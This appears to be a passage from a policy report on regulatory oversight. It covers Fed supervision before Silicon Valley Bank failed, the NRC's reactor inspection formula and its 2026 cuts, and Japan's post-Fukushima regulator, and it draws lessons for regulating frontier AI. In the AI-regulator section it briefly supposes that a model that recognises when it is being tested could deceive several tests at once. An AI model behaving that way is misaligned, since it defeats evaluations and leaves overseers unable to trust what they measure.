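The reviewers blamed SVB's managers first, but also the rule changes of 2018 and 2019. Under the earlier rules, SVB would have needed enough liquid assets to survive a month of stress. The reviewers calculated that it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. SVB would also have had to count unrealised losses on some of its bonds, which would have lowered its regulatory capital by $1.9 billion. Either requirement might have made the bank act sooner.

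These effects are real but modest. SVB reported equity of $15.5 billion, and the older capital rule would have left out the losses on most of its bonds because the bank had classified those bonds as investments to hold until maturity. Making up a 9% shortfall in liquid assets would not have covered withdrawals of 85% of deposits. ABA Banking Journal's *Post-mortem reports on bank failures highlight supervisory missteps, call for changes* (2023) quotes a passage in which the reviewers accept that higher requirements may not have prevented the failure. The reviewers also noted that SVB might have managed its size to stay out of the stricter regime.

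The American Action Forum, a policy group, argues in *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* that the reviewers should have blamed inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening instead of the 2018 law. But other banks faced the same interest rates, and SVB had removed the hedges that would have protected it from rising rates.

The 2018 changes probably did more harm by delaying close supervision. SVB's holdings of bonds that it planned to keep until maturity grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $98 billion in 2021. The larger team did not report on its first examinations of liquidity and capital until November 2021, when the bank had already taken on most of the risk.

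### Did supervisors become less assertive?

Staff repeatedly told the reviewers that after 2018 they felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. In 2021 staff told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

No written policy required this caution. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the commentator bankregblog, called the review's conclusions about it both its most interesting and its most nebulous. Staff explaining a failure also have an incentive to say that their superiors held them back.

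A second review, by the consultancy Starling Advisory Group, disputes this account. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, announced its first findings in September 2026. According to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling found that supervisors knew or should have known of the main vulnerabilities by March 2022. It attributed the delay in acting partly to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion about who could decide. It did not think the 2018 changes, or any directive from Bowman's predecessor Randal Quarles, had caused the delay.

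Both reviews have weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that its staff wrote the first review with hindsight and in under seven weeks. Michael Barr, who commissioned that review, had overseen supervision since July 2022. Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticised Starling's connections to Quarles. Campbell (2026), in *Fed SVB probe pledges to be apolitical. Observers aren't so sure*, reported doubts about the new review's neutrality before it had any results. Its preliminary findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews, according to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, so they add little new evidence.

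Both reviews describe supervisors who waited for certainty, so they agree more than the political argument suggests, but they disagree about when the habit began. Starling is probably right that it was old, because the Federal Reserve reviewers themselves found similar lessons in internal reviews from after 2008, which nobody had formally completed. The abandoned memorandum of 2021 suggests that the habit also got worse.

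### Slow escalation

The evidence for slow escalation is the strongest because it comes from dated records rather than memory. In late 2021 the new team considered rating SVB's governance "deficient". The team and other officials in San Francisco and Washington decided they did not yet have the support for that rating, since the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and they postponed the ratings until August 2022.

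Examiners also saw weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk in 2020 and 2021, but passed them on as advice. When the bank began failing its own liquidity stress tests, supervisors accepted its description of the shortfall as "operational", although the shortfall violated a regulation and should have led to an urgent finding. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* describes notes from a January 2023 meeting that left open whether the bank's liquidity rating would go up or down.

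The Federal Reserve's structure made this worse. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to change SVB's ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from the Board's staff, who also graded its work. From 2019 to 2022, the Board's staff gave its supervision of regional and large banks one of the top two grades every year, and in 2022 they praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising SVB. They were poorly placed to notice the delay because they had taken part in the decisions that caused it.

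Faster escalation might not have saved SVB. An order from the Fed in late 2021 could have made the bank hedge its bonds before interest rates rose. If the order had come a year later, the bank would have had to raise capital or sell bonds at a loss, as it was trying to do when it failed.

### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Bowman, whom President Trump promoted to vice chair for supervision in 2025, has changed what examiners look for and what they can demand. The Federal Reserve published new operating principles in November 2025. The longer *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) replaced them in April 2026.

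| | Earlier practice | April 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Formal finding on a bank's soundness | A matter that supervisors consider important | A deficiency that creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already caused such harm |
| Confirming a repair | Supervisors can test it themselves and ask whether it will last | Supervisors rely on the bank's internal audit if it is satisfactory, and close the finding promptly |
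| Horizontal reviews of large banks | Annual reviews of capital, liquidity and cybersecurity | Only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs |

Examiners can still raise smaller weaknesses, but only as observations that the bank is free to ignore. If the bank finds a problem itself and promptly starts to fix it, examiners will normally treat that problem as an observation too. Enforcement for an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of "abnormal" harm, where "abnormal" means substantially more than significant. The vice chair can grant exceptions to these tests.

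The principles took effect without formal rule-making (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles*, 2026), so a later vice chair could withdraw them just as easily. The other two federal bank supervisors, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, made a binding rule in August 2026. It allows a finding if an imprudent practice "could reasonably be expected" to cause material harm, according to the National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Rules to Refocus Bank Supervision*. This test seems easier to meet than the Federal Reserve's.

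The Independent's *Federal Reserve releases new guidance for bank oversight* (2025) reported that Bowman has also moved to cut the Federal Reserve's regulatory staff by about 30%, mostly by not replacing people who leave. The number of supervision staff had already fallen by 3% between 2016 and 2022, while banks' assets grew by 37%.

### The case for the reforms

Bowman argued in a January 2026 speech, *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, that supervision can drift towards subjective or tangential issues and away from the risks that make banks fail. SVB is good evidence for this, because its supervisors issued many findings about computer access and data but did not thoroughly examine interest-rate risk. The inspector general also thought that large-bank supervisors tended to concentrate on risk-management processes, and recommended more attention to financial indicators. A critic who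 testified to the House Oversight Committee in 2023 compared this style of examination to management consulting. He wanted examiners to use their existing powers on core financial risks, which he thought would help more than simply adding rules or getting tougher.

Fewer findings could also lead banks to take each one more seriously. SVB's directors often treated findings as a compliance exercise, and a list of 31 made that easier. The principles require supervisors to describe in plain language each deficiency and what would count as fixing it, which should make it harder for a bank to claim it misunderstood.

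### The case against them

The test for a formal finding is the weakest part of the reforms. At SVB, supervisors already thought they needed more evidence than they had, and the test requires supervisors to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. The estimate only has to be plausible, which helps. But in November 2021 SVB was growing, interest rates were close to zero and a run would have seemed remote, so supervisors might have struggled to justify even the six liquidity findings they did issue. By late 2022 the test would have been easy to meet. Under the principles, significant harm includes a large, rapid outflow of cash, or a loss that would leave a bank short of capital if its assets were valued at market prices. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that SVB's unrealised losses exceeded its capital. However,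 supervisors had already downgraded the bank by late 2022.

A similar test would suit an AI regulator even less, because the harms it would try to prevent are much harder to estimate than the effect of rising interest rates on a bond portfolio.

Process and financial risk are also harder to separate than the principles imply. SVB's poor liquidity models and weak board were failures of process that contributed to its financial losses. Another principle bars examiners from requiring banks to place collateral with the Federal Reserve in advance as a condition of borrowing from the discount window, its emergency lending facility. Yet Starling listed SVB's lack of readiness to borrow there as one cause of its failure.

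Barr, who remained on the Board, said in November 2025 that the staff cuts would slow supervisors' responses and make them less able to look ahead. Dropping procedural work will free some time, but forward-looking analysis of a bank's finances takes skilled staff as well as time.

The effect on examiners' willingness to act may be more damaging. Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites several people who said that supervisors had sidelined examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, warned in the article that examiners will learn that pushing banks harder leads to reprimands and lost promotions. The principles also encourage banks to report supervisors who do not follow them. If fear of being wrong delayed action at SVB, as Starling concluded, these changes are likely to increase that fear.

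Other reforms deal with the delay more directly. Examiners can now take concerns straight to senior supervisors in monthly reports, though this will help only if they are willing to include those concerns. In October 2026 Bowman announced that five regional leaders would each become accountable for all supervision in their region, replacing a structure based on the 12 Reserve Bank districts. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) explains that she blamed the old structure's many committees for slow decisions. A single accountable leader might have decided on SVB's ratings sooner in late 2021. But the SVB team also thought the case for a downgrade was not yet strong enough, so clearer authority might not have changed the result.

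## US nuclear regulation: a formula for how much to inspect

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees 95 commercial reactors, has given every plant a fixed minimum of inspection. It adds more according to a published table, based largely on how much each fault raises the chance of a reactor accident. This leaves its staff less to settle by discussion than Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors, who had to agree among themselves before they could escalate and took too long. In 2026 the NRC cut the minimum by more than a third.

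### From Three Mile Island to the complaints of the 1990s

The NRC was placing its own staff at plants before the country's worst nuclear accident. The NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* dates the first trial of these resident inspectors to 1974, and the NRC launched the full programme in 1978. Residents work at one site every day, so they see how operators and maintenance crews behave when no special inspection is under way.

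On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on health, but the accident led the agency to tighten its oversight. In March 2026 Commissioner Crowell reminded his fellow commissioners that investigators thought the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing new plants to pay enough attention to those already running (*Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014*).

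At first the accident slowed the resident programme, because the NRC sent some of its staff to deal with the emergency. At the end of September 1979 it had 40 inspectors on site, short of its goal of 49. By then the NRC was planning to have 157 inspectors at 86 sites within a year. It also wanted them to watch routine work more closely, and listed things to look for, such as the wrong lubricant or an unauthorised wire bypassing a circuit. It planned for teams to visit plants and examine each one's operation as a whole.

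The NRC also began to grade how well companies ran their plants. Under the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, officials periodically gave each plant numerical grades in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. Companies complained that the grades depended on who was grading and that inspectors spent too much time on matters with little effect on safety. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, threatened deep cuts unless the agency changed.

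NRC staff proposed a replacement in January 1999, and the Reactor Oversight Process began in April 2000. The industry wanted less inspection, but its complaint about the grades was fair. The NRC's top staff official acknowledges in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) that people saw the old process as inconsistent, highly subjective and opaque.

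### The Reactor Oversight Process

The process, which Japan later used as a model for its own inspections, divides safety into seven "cornerstones". Three concern the reactor: preventing events that could disrupt it, keeping backup systems ready, and maintaining the physical barriers around the fuel. The others are emergency preparedness, radiation protection for workers, radiation protection for the public, and security.

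Every plant receives a baseline inspection programme covering all seven areas. In 2000 this took about 2,165 hours a year at each site. At least two resident inspectors do much of the work, and specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit.

Companies also report performance indicators every quarter, such as the number of unplanned reactor shutdowns. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a campaign group that sat on the panel evaluating the pilot programme, counted nearly 20 indicators. Each indicator changes from green to white, yellow or red as it crosses set thresholds.

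Inspectors' findings receive the same four colours. A finding must involve poor performance by the company, such as a bad maintenance procedure that led to a pump breaking down. The breakdown alone is not a finding. For most reactor faults, analysts then estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage above the plant's normal level. The thresholds below come from the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), and the responses come from the Action Matrix in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

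| Grade | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | Response to a single finding |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 | Column 1: baseline inspection only |
| White | From 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Column 2: inspectors review the company's analysis of the cause |
| Yellow | From 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Column 3: inspectors also check for themselves how far the problem extends |
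| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | Column 4: inspectors review the whole plant, including its safety culture |

A second set of thresholds, ten times lower, applies to the chance of a large, early release of radioactive material. More than one Yellow also puts a plant in Column 4. As a plant moves up the columns, more senior NRC officials sign the letters it receives and meet its managers. In Column 4, the company normally has to explain itself to the commissioners within six months, and inspectors also examine whether the NRC responded properly while the plant was declining. A plant in Column 5 may not operate.

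Officials can depart from the matrix, but the NRC's executive director has to approve each exception, and the agency publishes the reasons. The bank supervisors who put off downgrading Silicon Valley Bank in late 2021 did not have to justify the delay in public.

### From a broken generator to an extra inspection

The estimates of core damage come from probabilistic risk assessment, a method that breaks possible accidents into steps and multiplies the probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power about three times a century. Each of its two backup generators has a 3% chance of failing to start. If both fail, the operators have a 10% chance of not restoring power before the core overheats. The yearly chance of core damage by this route is 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or about 3 in a million. (These numbers are invented, and the sum leaves out faults that could disable both generators at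 once, which a real assessment would include.)

An inspector then discovers that one generator could not have started at any time in the past 30 days, because the company's maintenance instructions were wrong. With one working generator, the yearly chance would be 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 90 in a million, an increase of about 87 in a million. Since the fault lasted 30 days, analysts multiply the increase by 30/365 and get about 7 in a million, which makes the finding White. The finding would have been Green if the fault had lasted three days, and Yellow if it had lasted six months.

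The company has to repair the generator whatever the grade. Meanwhile, an internal NRC board reviews the case, and a panel of officials agrees on a preliminary grade. The NRC aims to settle the final grade within 255 days of identifying the problem. The plant then moves to Column 2, and inspectors check that the company understands the cause and that its repairs will prevent a repeat. This usually takes one or two inspectors about a week, or 40 to 80 hours, on top of roughly 2,000 hours of baseline inspection a year. If the inspectors are satisfied, the plant returns to Column 1.

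The extra inspection is therefore small unless a plant is in serious trouble, and few plants are. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the top category for 2025 and the other five were in the second. Most plants receive almost entirely baseline inspection, so the amount of baseline inspection matters more than the details of the matrix.

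### Davis-Besse: green until the hole was found

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio were repairing cracked nozzles in the lid of the reactor vessel when they found a cavity in the steel. Plants of this type dissolve boric acid in their cooling water to help control the nuclear reaction. The water had been leaking through a crack for years, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick was holding in the high-pressure coolant at the cavity.

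Davis-Besse had been in Column 1, and its indicators were green. Most indicators count events such as shutdowns and equipment failures, and the corrosion had not yet caused any. One indicator did track leaking coolant, but the leak was too slow to cross its threshold. Other signs included rust and boric acid that kept clogging air filters and coolers. The company cleaned the equipment more often, and NRC inspectors who knew of some of these problems did not connect them with the vessel. A formula can only grade faults that someone has found, so the NRC could grade this one Red only after the corrosion was discovered. The plant stayed shut for two years.

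The NRC could also have found the cavity sooner. In 2001, worried about cracked nozzles at similar plants, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse for an inspection by the end of the year. Officials instead let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision. The Action Matrix could not prevent such a delay, because it applied only once there was a finding to grade.

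Afterwards the NRC ordered plants with similar reactors to inspect their vessel heads regularly. In 2004, on the advice of its Davis-Besse task force, it changed its assessment manual to use independent assessments of plants. In 2006 it gave safety culture a larger role in the process. A company in Column 4 must now normally have outsiders assess its safety culture, including whether employees feel free to report problems.

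The manual also covers small findings that share an underlying cause. If a plant has at least 20 findings in a year linked to human performance, or 12 linked to how it finds and fixes problems, the NRC notes a "theme" in its letter to the company. If either theme appears in three assessments in a row, it becomes a formal issue for inspectors to follow up. This partly addresses the weakness that Davis-Besse exposed, because inspectors can respond to a pattern before any one fault is serious, but only if they record the small findings.

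Baseline inspection also grew, peaking at nearly 2,400 hours per site between 2007 and 2012, according to Crowell. Davis-Besse was only one reason for the tightening, since the terrorist attacks of September 2001 had led the NRC to reassess its security inspections.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the building of new reactors, required the NRC to find ways to improve its inspections. In May 2025 President Trump directed the NRC by executive order to revise its oversight process to reduce unnecessary burdens. That July the NRC told inspectors to examine the minimum number of items each procedure allowed instead of the usual number.

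In January 2026 the commissioners approved two changes to the Action Matrix (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). A White finding no longer moves a plant to Column 2 if the company identified the problem itself. In the generator example, the plant would have stayed in Column 1 if its own staff had found the fault, although inspectors would still have followed it up. *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* (Nieh, 2025) argued that this encourages companies to look for their own problems. He is probably right, because a company has a reason not to look for faults if it expects an extra inspection for each one it reports.

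The other change is harder to defend. Three White findings in the same broad area of performance used to trigger the Column 3 inspection, but now a plant stays in Column 2 however many it has. Several modest faults in different systems can share a cause, such as poor management, and estimating the probability of core damage from each fault does not reveal that cause.

King proposed the largest change in February 2026. His paper gives these yearly hours for a typical site with two reactors:

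| Area | Hours before | Hours proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Problem-solving, indicators and follow-up of events | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

This is a cut of 38%, or 48% from the peak that Crowell cites. The commissioners approved it on 25 March with some changes, which *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) lists. They kept a team inspection of how companies find and correct problems, which King wanted to abolish, but made it smaller and moved it from every two years to every three. They also reduced the main engineering inspection from once a year to once every three years, which NRC staff expect to save a further 117 hours a year. That would put the total about 44% below the earlier level, before adding back the hours for the team inspection they kept.

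The NRC also narrowed what counts as a finding. A fault now generally needs to have had an actual effect, such as making a safety system unavailable. If it only reduced a safety margin and the system still worked, inspectors treat it as minor, so the company must correct it but it does not count as a finding. Early signs like those at Davis-Besse, where acid deposits had not yet stopped anything from working, could easily be minor under this test. The NRC's Region III office, which oversees Davis-Besse and other Midwestern plants, refused to concur with King's paper.

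King also recommended fewer hours for reviewing boric acid corrosion, the cause of the damage at Davis-Besse, citing a survey and the industry's performance.

### Do safer plants need less inspection?

The argument for the cuts is based mainly on the industry's improved safety record. King reports that events that could have led to core damage fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns since 2020 have averaged about half their level in the first five years of the process, and findings above Green have been about 70% less common since 2015 than before. Weaver, in *Commissioner Weaver’s Comments on SECY-26-0014*, attributes part of the improvement to equipment that plants added after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. If plants are physically safer, an hour of inspection probably prevents less harm than it used to.

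Some of the old work was also redundant, since inspectors checked flood protection under one procedure and much of the same equipment under two others. The NRC is keeping at least two resident inspectors at every site, and the commissioners allowed for hours to be restored if performance declines. Members of Congress had wanted savings too. At the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Hearing to Examine NRC's Proposed FY 2027 Budget* (2026), one speaker called the reduction one of the agency's recent successes.

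But plants achieved this record while the NRC was inspecting them for around 2,000 hours a year, so we cannot infer from it how they would have performed with 1,200. Inspection may have contributed to the improvement, in which case cutting it could reverse some of the gains. King accepts that the trends cannot be used to determine exactly how many hours the NRC needs. The trends justify some reduction, but only weakly support one as large as 38%.

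A related dispute is over whether to cut inspections that find little. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the cuts by saying that security, radiation and emergency inspections "don't yield a lot of findings" (Nilsen, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*). King points out that, over ten years, none of the White findings on how companies handle problems came from the team inspections he wanted to abolish. Marzano replies that engineering inspectors are looking for equipment that is close to failing, so most of what they find will be Green (*Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014*, 2026). He is right that the colour of past findings is a poor measure of such work, because if a company fixes a weakness while it is still Green, the NRC may never have a White finding to credit to the inspection.

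Marzano and Crowell both supported most of the package but worried about its combined effects. Fewer hours will probably produce fewer findings, and the higher bar will reduce the number further. Plants will then reach the thresholds of 20 and 12 less often, so the NRC may miss the patterns those thresholds are meant to catch. King's paper lists this as a possible drawback. Marzano and Crowell also wanted engineering inspections to stay annual at least until the NRC had reviewed the new version, but the Commission ultimately moved them to every three years.

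The NRC may be slow to notice if the cuts are a mistake. Suppose each of 95 reactors has a 1 in 50,000 chance of core damage a year. The fleet would have one accident about every 500 years, or about every 260 years if the cuts doubled the risk. The absence of an accident therefore won't be useful evidence in the NRC's review, due by December 2028. The agency will have to rely on shutdowns and near misses, because the number of Green findings will no longer be comparable with earlier years.

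Critics outside the agency are more worried about its independence. The White House can now review the agency's safety rules, and Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told Nilsen that the US no longer has an independent nuclear regulator. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (April 2026) objected to a decision to phase out NRC-led mock terrorist attacks. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), writing about the licensing reforms, also warned against losing public confidence in independent oversight.

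In their March decision, the commissioners refer to the agency's focus shifting "from oversight to licensing" and tell staff to prepare inspectors for licensing work. This is uncomfortably close to what investigators criticised after Three Mile Island, although every plant now has resident inspectors and a record of performance that did not exist in 1979. But specialists who move to licensing may be hard to get back if the NRC later decides it cut inspection too much.

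### What an AI regulator would be missing

The Action Matrix depends on a method of estimating accident probabilities that the NRC and the companies both accept. They can dispute how long a generator was broken or how likely the other generator was to start, but they agree on what to calculate. They also have decades of records on how often pumps, valves and generators fail, from dozens of plants with similar designs. Both accept core damage as the event to measure. It usually comes before any serious harm to the public, so the NRC can grade a fault by how much it raised the probability of core damage.

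Frontier AI has no accepted equivalent. Regulators and developers have not agreed on an event comparable to core damage, and they lack long records of how often safeguards fail. Each new model can also differ enough from the last to make old failure rates unreliable. Even with good data on each safeguard, a regulator would need to know whether the safeguards fail independently before multiplying their failure probabilities. If a model can recognise when developers are testing it, it could defeat several tests at once with the same deception. An AI regulator that graded findings by their effect on the chance of catastrophe would give them the same false precision as the FSA's risk scores.

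The NRC also lacks numerical risk estimates for some findings. It grades many security and emergency preparedness findings by fixed criteria, and its *Technical Basis for the Significance Determination Process (SDP) Using Qualitative Criteria* (2019) covers findings whose risk its usual tools cannot easily estimate. An AI regulator could similarly describe serious events in words and tell developers in advance what response each would trigger. Its officials would still have to judge how serious each event was, and developers could complain, as nuclear companies did in the 1990s, that the answer depended on who was judging. The NRC's baseline programme would be easier to copy, because a regulator can set a minimum number of inspection hours for every developer without estimating any probabilities.

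## Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority: a new regulator created after a disaster

Japan tightened nuclear regulation much more abruptly than the US did after Three Mile Island. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and by May 2012 none was running. That September the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced the old regulator, and since July 2013 companies have had to meet its new standards before restarting a reactor. According to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026), 15 reactors have restarted. The shutdown was probably an overcorrection, as critics argue, but their case against the regulator is weaker.

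### The regulator that failed

Before the accident, the main regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which also promoted nuclear power. METI moved its officials to new posts every two or three years, so someone might supervise reactors between jobs in trade and energy policy, and few stayed long enough to become experts. An official who was hard on the power companies could also expect to work later for colleagues who wanted more reactors.

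Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 and called the accident man-made. It found that the power companies had captured their regulators, largely because they knew so much more than the officials did. In the early 1990s, when a government safety panel considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all power, it asked the companies to help write the explanation of why plants did not need to. From 2006 the agency and TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, both knew that a tsunami high enough to flood the site could cause such a loss, but the agency did not make TEPCO fix the problem. The agency also knew of measures that the US regulator had ordered after the September 2001 attacks to keep reactors cool in a badly damaged plant, but it did not require them in Japan.

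More inspection would have done little to reduce the tsunami risk, because the agency already knew of the danger. It lacked the will to impose costs on the industry, and its position inside METI made it harder to do so.

### Building the new authority

The prime minister appoints the NRA's five commissioners with parliament's consent. The NRA is attached to the Environment Ministry, which keeps it separate from METI, and it began with 500 staff and an annual budget of ¥50 billion (about $600 million), according to World Nuclear News' *New Japanese regulator takes over*.

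Many of those staff came from the old regulator. To weaken their loyalty to METI, the 2012 law barred them from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear power, although it allowed exceptions for the first five years. The rule removes one reason to be lenient with the industry, but it also closes off much of a normal civil service career, which may discourage good people from joining.

The NRA gained expertise fastest by taking over another organisation. In March 2014 it absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, which had carried out technical analysis and inspections for the old regulator. The merger brought in hundreds of engineers and raised the NRA's total staff to around 1,000, according to The Japan Times' *NRA adds 384 staff from defunct agency* (2014). In January 2016 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent 19 senior regulators from other countries to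 review the NRA. The reviewers noted in the IAEA's *Report of the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Japan* (2016) that the NRA itself still thought it had too few qualified people. They doubted that it could recruit and keep enough of them, and suggested better pay and benefits and a clear path to senior posts.

The NRA has also borrowed staff from the industry. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a campaign group, objects in *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026) that some of these secondees work in the licensing departments and regional offices. They are not allowed to handle matters involving their own employers, and they are a small share of the NRA's 1,064 staff. But the practice is in tension with a law that stops officials from returning to METI.

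The new standards of July 2013 covered earthquakes, tsunamis, severe accidents and terrorism, and applied to existing plants as well as new ones. Previously, licensed companies generally did not have to meet later requirements, so the oldest plants could remain the least protected. The owner of the Tomari plant in northern Japan had to raise the ground shaking the plant could withstand from 550 to 693 gal (a unit of acceleration) and is building a 19-metre seawall. An AI regulator will also have to decide whether new standards should cover models already in use.

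### Fifteen restarts and one refusal

Companies have applied to restart 25 existing reactors, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. Besides the 15 that have restarted, three have passed the NRA's review but remain shut. The NRA has refused one, and one company has withdrawn its applications for two. That leaves four still under review. These cases show how much the time varied:

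| Reactors | Applied | Outcome of the review | Restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai 1 and 2 | July 2013 | Passed in September 2014 | August and October 2015 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 and 7 | September 2013 | Passed in 2017 | Unit 6 in January 2026 |
| Tomari 3 | July 2013 | Passed in July 2025 | Planned for 2027 |
| Tsuruga 2 | November 2015 | Refused in 2024 because of an active fault under the site | No |
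| Hamaoka 3 and 4 | 2014 and 2015 | Company withdrew in September 2026 | No |

The single refusal makes the NRA look more lenient than it was. Companies never applied to restart eight of the 33 reactors that could still operate, and they are dismantling more than 20 others. The cost of meeting the new standards probably influenced some of those decisions, although the Fukushima reactors were beyond repair and others were old.

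Tomari 3's review was the longest, at nearly 12 years. JAIF, the nuclear industry's association, attributes much of the delay to confirming that the site had no active faults. According to World Nuclear News' *Regulator agrees Japan's Tomari 3 meets safety requirements*, the company's president blamed "a lack of specialised knowledge". The NRA was right to demand an answer about the faults, as the Tsuruga case shows. But 12 years is too long to take to establish that a site is acceptable, whether the company or the regulator lacked the expertise.

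Politicians have become keener on nuclear power. A 2012 law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one extension of up to 20. In 2023 parliament changed the rules to let some run for more than 60 years. One of the NRA's five commissioners voted against the NRA's part in the change, saying that it did not improve safety. The government's 2025 energy plan also dropped a promise to reduce dependence on nuclear power.

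### Strict reviews, weak inspections

Although the NRA reviewed restart applications strictly, its routine inspections were weak. The IAEA's reviewers praised its independence and how quickly it had learned from Fukushima, but found that laws and ordinances fixed the timing and content of most inspections, so the NRA could not easily spend more time on a plant that performed badly.

The NRA's main operating inspections took place four times a year and lasted about two weeks. Outside those and other scheduled inspections, inspectors had no general legal right to enter a plant and relied on agreements with the companies. Resident inspectors visited almost every day, but legally these visits were only "assessments". If they noticed a problem, they needed approval from the commission or a senior official to begin a formal inspection, and only then could the NRA order a repair. Unannounced inspections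 were possible in theory but did not happen. For inspections during a shutdown, the company had to apply before the NRA could inspect the plant.

The NRA had inherited much of this system, which an IAEA team had criticised as too complex in 2007. It had also put most of its effort into the restart reviews. It did not record how many hours it spent inspecting or reviewing each type of facility, so it could not tell whether its staff were working where the risk was greatest. Its inspectors also had too little training. Japan's 150 inspectors took a two-week course, while their American counterparts had two years of training, according to The Jakarta Post's *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* (2016).

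Parliament amended the law in 2017, and in April 2020, nine years after the accident, the NRA began a new inspection programme based partly on the American one. An IAEA team that returned in early 2020 welcomed the NRA's wider powers of access, which include unannounced inspections. A new regulator can rewrite technical standards in months, but it has to wait for parliament to change inspection powers set in statute.

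The NRA barred TEPCO from operating its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant from April 2021 to December 2023 because of weak security. In one case, an employee had used a colleague's identity card to enter a control room.

### Falsified data at Hamaoka

A long review can also miss what a company hides. Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant stands on a coast where seismologists expect a very large earthquake, so the NRA needed a sound estimate of how hard the ground could shake. In September 2023, after years of review, the NRA accepted the company's estimate of 1,200 gal. In February 2025 a whistleblower told the NRA that the data might be fraudulent, according to Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*.

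Outside lawyers whom Chubu appointed confirmed the fraud in September 2026. Chubu had told the NRA that it generated 20 sets of simulated seismic waves and used the one closest to the average. In fact, its staff first chose the set they wanted, then picked 19 others that made it look average. Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026) reports that the lawyers found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments.

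The NRA's reviewers could not have caught the fraud by checking the arithmetic on those 20 waves. They would have needed every wave that Chubu had generated, or simulations of their own. An AI regulator that sees only the test results a developer selects would have the same problem, however many staff it assigns to read them.

The slow review may have contributed to the fraud. Chubu's managers had prioritized an early restart and harshly reprimanded the application team over the delays, according to Business Day's *Chubu Electric president and chair resign over falsified quake‑safety data* (2026). That pressure doesn't excuse the staff, and The Straits Times' *Japan's top Chubu execs to resign* reports irregular data from as early as 2012, before the company had applied. But a regulator that delays a valuable product for years should expect stronger attempts to mislead it.

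Chubu's president and chairman resigned, and the company says it will apply again after it reorganises. In late November, it submitted a plan to prevent a repeat, as METI had ordered (*Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal*, 2026).

### How many people the shutdown killed

When the reactors stopped, power companies burned more imported fossil fuel and raised their prices. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) estimated how many people died as a result. They argued that higher prices led people to use less electricity, and that some died in very cold weather because they had cut back on heating.

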